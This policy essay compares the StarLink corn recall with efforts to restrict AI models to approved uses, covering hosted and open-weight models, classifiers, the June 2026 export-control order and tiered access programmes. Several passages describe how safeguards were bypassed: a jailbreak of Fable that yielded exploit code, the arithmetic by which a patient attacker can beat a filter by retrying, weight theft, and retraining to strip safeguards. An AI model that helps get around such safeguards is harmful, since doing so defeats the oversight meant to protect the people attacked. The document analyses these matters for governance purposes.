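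The panel saw a low probability that StarLink had made anyone allergic, because people had eaten so little of its Cry9C protein. Even a bushel of pure StarLink contained only about 0.3 grams of Cry9C, roughly the weight of one kernel. But scientists knew almost nothing about how much of a protein it takes to make a person allergic. For one milk protein, the panel cited a range from one nanogram to several milligrams. EPA's high-end estimate of exposure in 2000, 57 micrograms a day, falls within that range. Proteins differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the low dose was only partly reassuring.

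The panel met again in July 2001 and kept both conclusions. Aventis had asked EPA to allow up to 20 parts per billion of Cry9C in food. The panel could not recommend any limit because it lacked the data to be reasonably certain that exposure would be harmless. So EPA left the lawful amount at zero, as International Information Programs' *Science Panel Says "StarLink" Protein Is Potential Allergen* (2001) reports.

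In 2000, the panel predicted that a highly potent allergen in corn products would become apparent within a few years. EPA's 2007 white paper found no reports since 2001 that reliably linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C. Exposure fell steeply over the same period, so the lack of such reports mostly shows that tiny amounts were harmless and is weaker evidence about the amounts people ate in 1999 and 2000.

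As far as anyone can tell, enforcement failed to keep StarLink out of food, but the corn did not harm anyone. In October 2000, EPA's Stephen Johnson held Aventis responsible for the leak, but said that EPA had no evidence of allergic reactions and considered any risk extremely low.

The lack of proven harm weakens the case that approving StarLink was a public health disaster, but it does not show that the restriction worked or that it was pointless. The leak exposed people before anyone knew whether they would react, and it left no record of who had eaten what. A leak of another product might do more harm. Taylor and Tick noted that scientists were already planning crops to produce pharmaceuticals, and a trace of a drug in corn flour could be more dangerous than a trace of Cry9C.

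### Five conditions for an enforceable restriction

These cases suggest five conditions that make a use restriction enforceable. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, drug law allows most unapproved uses, so it needs little control over what doctors prescribe. StarLink failed the first four conditions and met the fifth only slowly.

1. *Whoever holds the product can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one.* Taylor and Tick point out that the farmer was the only person in the chain who knew for certain what he had planted, and he controlled only the first sale. Neither the elevators nor the neighbours whose fields had caught the pollen could tell.

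2. *Following the rule pays.* Keeping StarLink separate cost money and usually earned the farmer nothing extra. It could even be hard to find a lawful buyer: in October 2000, Tyson Foods announced that it would not feed StarLink to its chickens. A regulator can improve the incentives with penalties or subsidies, but cancelling the company's registration did not directly punish a farmer or an elevator.

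3. *A test exists before the product goes on sale.* *StarLink Corn: A Risk Analysis* (2002), an article in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, argued that regulators should require valid tests so that enforcement is possible. USDA had validated two commercial kits for StarLink by December 2000, three months after the first recall. By the following July, millers had tested 85,000 truckloads and found StarLink in 1.2% of them. With the same kits in 1998, mills could have turned away many of the contaminated loads before they became food.

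4. *Small leaks are tolerable.* This depends on the law as well as on the hazard. The limit that Aventis proposed, 20 parts per billion, was about the smallest amount the kits could detect, so it would have legalised the traces that testing was likely to miss. Rebecca Goldburg of the campaign group Environmental Defense suggested another route, in which FDA would treat low levels of Cry9C as an unavoidable contaminant. Either approach would have made the restriction easier to enforce, but only by accepting a risk that EPA's advisers could not measure. For a product that is dangerous in trace amounts, a regulator has no such option, and the other four conditions have to be correspondingly stronger.

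5. *The regulator can withdraw the product.* Farmers buy new hybrid corn seed every year, so cancelling StarLink's registration cut off most of the supply by the next planting. The corn already in storage, and the gene in other companies' seed, took much longer to remove. In July 2001, EPA expected Cry9C to be essentially gone from grain in two to three years and from finished foods in four to five. Its advisers agreed, but warned that traces of the gene might remain detectable for far longer.

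## Would an AI model approved only for certain uses stay within them?

A model that runs on its provider's servers could stay mostly within its approved uses, because the provider receives every request and can refuse it, but a model that anyone can download probably could not. Some people would try to get around the restriction on either kind of model, whereas StarLink got into human food mostly by accident.

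A use-restricted AI approval would let a company offer a model only for named uses or to named classes of user. For example, a regulator might let a model look for security flaws in a customer's own software but not in anyone else's. The United States has no licence like this. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to let the government examine new models before release, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that it expressly creates no licensing requirement. However, AI companies restrict their own customers in this way, and ten days after the order, the government used export law to restrict two models made by one company.

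### One product, many uses

The same StarLink kernel could feed a chicken or go into a taco shell, and grain elevators mixed it with corn meant for both uses. Similarly, people can use the same general-purpose AI model to draft letters, summarise contracts or search computer code for flaws. A model can also pass through many firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models made by the AI company Anthropic, and other businesses build products on them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study of the EU's AI law, points out that firms along this chain can change what a system is for, and that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system is already hard to discern.

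A model is harder to restrict than corn in one respect, because a permitted request and a forbidden one may be worded identically. Anyone who knew that a load of corn was StarLink could tell whether it had gone to a feedlot, as allowed, or to a flour mill. But a programmer who asks a model for the flaws in a piece of code may own that code or may be planning to attack its owner.

In another respect, an AI model is easier than StarLink corn to keep within its approved uses. A forbidden use of a model usually begins with somebody asking for it, whereas StarLink pollen drifted onto the fields of people who had never heard of the corn.

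### Models on a provider's servers

The StarLink recall suggests that a restriction is enforceable when someone can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, people benefit from complying, a test for violations exists, small violations are tolerable, and the regulator can withdraw the product. A hosted model meets most of these conditions better than StarLink did.

The closest AI equivalent to a split approval is a pair of Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anthropic enforces the split itself. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

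The use of an AI model can be checked in ways that grain elevators could not check StarLink. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, do part of this checking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes further layers. The company's systems can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. They can also look across everything an account has asked, because attackers and defenders often ask similar technical questions.

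A classifier often can't distinguish an attacker from a defender, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This lets fewer dangerous requests through, but lawful users lose part of what they paid for. The provider therefore has a commercial reason to loosen the classifiers, much as StarLink's sellers had little reason to emphasize buffer zones.

Tests of a model's safeguards are less conclusive than tests of corn. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the US government, a British government institute and private firms, which together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6. Such testing finds weaknesses but doesn't prove that none remain. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend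 access* (2026) that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

A small leak also matters more when people evade a filter deliberately, because they can keep trying. Anthropic reports that a classifier it added to Fable in June blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 69 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic expects the answers that slip through to be too vague to help an attacker. Still, a filter that works very well against careless users can fail against a patient attacker unless the provider also monitors accounts and makes new ones hard to open.

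How much a breach matters depends on the forbidden use. A regulator can ignore it if a model approved only for office work occasionally helps with a school essay, but not if the model helps with even one working attack on a power grid.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works once people have downloaded the model. The developer of an open-weight model can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the licence, much like the tag on a bag of StarLink seed, states the restriction without enforcing it. The developer can't see the requests or tell who is making them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so tests of the released version may not apply to the version people run.

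Withdrawing a model is even harder. StarLink dwindled once seed sales stopped, but a model file doesn't wear out and can be copied thousands of times. A regulator could stop the developer from releasing the next version, but the old one would keep all its abilities.

The need for hardware partly restrains users, because running a large model takes a lot of computing power, which many of them would have to rent. But a company that rents out processors does not ordinarily see what its customers ask their models. Prosecutors can still charge someone who uses a downloaded model to commit a crime, but this punishes the crime and does little to keep the model within its approved uses.

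A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's open-weight release should therefore assume that people will use the model for anything it can do. EPA adopted a similar rule for biotech crops in 2001, when it stopped approving them for feed alone.

A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In a lesser breach in April 2026, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach a version of Mythos that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). They apparently did not get a copy of the model, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

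### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how Amazon took its report to the administration on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat.

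At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would now need a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

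The order restricted who could use Fable rather than what they could use it for. Without a licence, a Canadian lawyer could not use it even to summarise a contract. An American could lawfully have used it for anything the safeguards allowed, if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from others. StarLink had caused a similar problem, and food companies that couldn't tell which yellow corn was free of StarLink stopped using yellow corn altogether.

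The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said it gave access to the cyber capabilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. The news site Semafor reported a second motive for the controls, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the Fable bypass.

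Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the company did not consider it a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and in one case had written code showing how to exploit the flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that had released earlier Kimi models for anyone to download.

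Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom the company showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

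The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the government's authority at least plausible and thought that a model's weights fit export law best. But a control on weights alone would not have applied to ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

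Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Sacks denied any connection. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew the company could comply only by cutting off every user, and that they had used a rule about foreigners to take the model off the market.

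On June 26, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organisations, which he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a summary by the broadcaster DW. The department could restore the restrictions if the company failed to do so. Anthropic had also added the new classifier, although it blocked routine coding work more often.

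Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order worked far better as a withdrawal than the StarLink recall did. It cut off every user within a few hours, whereas the corn industry kept testing for more than seven years. But the order could not separate the people it was aimed at from everyone else, so lawful users lost a lawful product. StarLink's controls had failed in a different way, by letting forbidden corn into the food supply.

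### Access for approved organisations

OpenAI accepted a restriction before its next launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI objected to making this kind of restriction the norm because it kept good tools from the people who defend computer systems. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the public got the model on July 9, after the government agreed.

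Anthropic's current restrictions are more elaborate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security work:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
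| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

Applicants must prove their identity, and an individual may have to show a passport and take a live selfie. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the upper two tiers loses the special access until it is back within the limit. Some uses, such as extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier.

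The programme also restricts intermediaries, which StarLink's terms barely addressed. EPA had no comparable control over what a grain elevator did with a farmer's corn. Under the programme, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission for each service, and Anthropic does not yet allow products that let a firm's customers send their own requests to the model.

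Customers have a reason to comply because they want access and Anthropic can take it away. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps records of Mythos requests for 30 days to look for misuse. But eligible customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would not retain their data can keep that agreement for now, which makes misuse harder to investigate.

Vetting also gives the vendors a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small firm may be as trustworthy as a large one but still have to wait because it lacks the right certificates.

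### When a customer changes the purpose

European law puts the responsibility on whoever changes the use. The EU's AI Act imposes its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for and includes software that screens job applicants. Under *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider, and the rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank candidates therefore takes on the provider's duties. The original provider no longer has those duties for that system but must cooperate and supply information, according to the summary of the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

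The European rule puts the duty on the party that knows about the new use, whereas EPA made StarLink's registrant liable for its customers. The European rule makes sense for an employer or a bank that operates openly, but it helps little against someone who conceals the new purpose.

The rule is also largely untested. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The obligations will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

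### Regulating uses, models or developers

EPA licensed StarLink as a product, limited its use and also held the company responsible. People debating AI policy often treat these three measures as competing proposals.

Supporters of regulating uses argue that a model causes harm only when someone uses it. Laws on hiring, lending and medicine already exist, with regulators who know those fields, and harmless uses can go ahead without permission. But this approach requires someone who can see how the model is being used. It works better for regulating a bank than for stopping an anonymous attacker, and it offers little protection once a dangerous model is available for download.

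Regulating models means deciding before release whether a model is safe enough to offer, while there is only one copy to control. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. But a capable model nearly always has both good and bad uses, and there is no agreed threshold for refusing to approve one. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, partly because no such scale existed in June.

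Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the June order "cartoonish", and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued for the third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They proposed that the law single out the largest developers, by a measure such as spending on AI research, and regulate how those companies manage risk. Such rules could cover a company's security and the models it uses only internally, which a rule about customers' uses would not. The rules would miss a smaller firm that builds something dangerous cheaply. A well-run developer would also have no more control than a careless one over copies of a model whose weights it had published.
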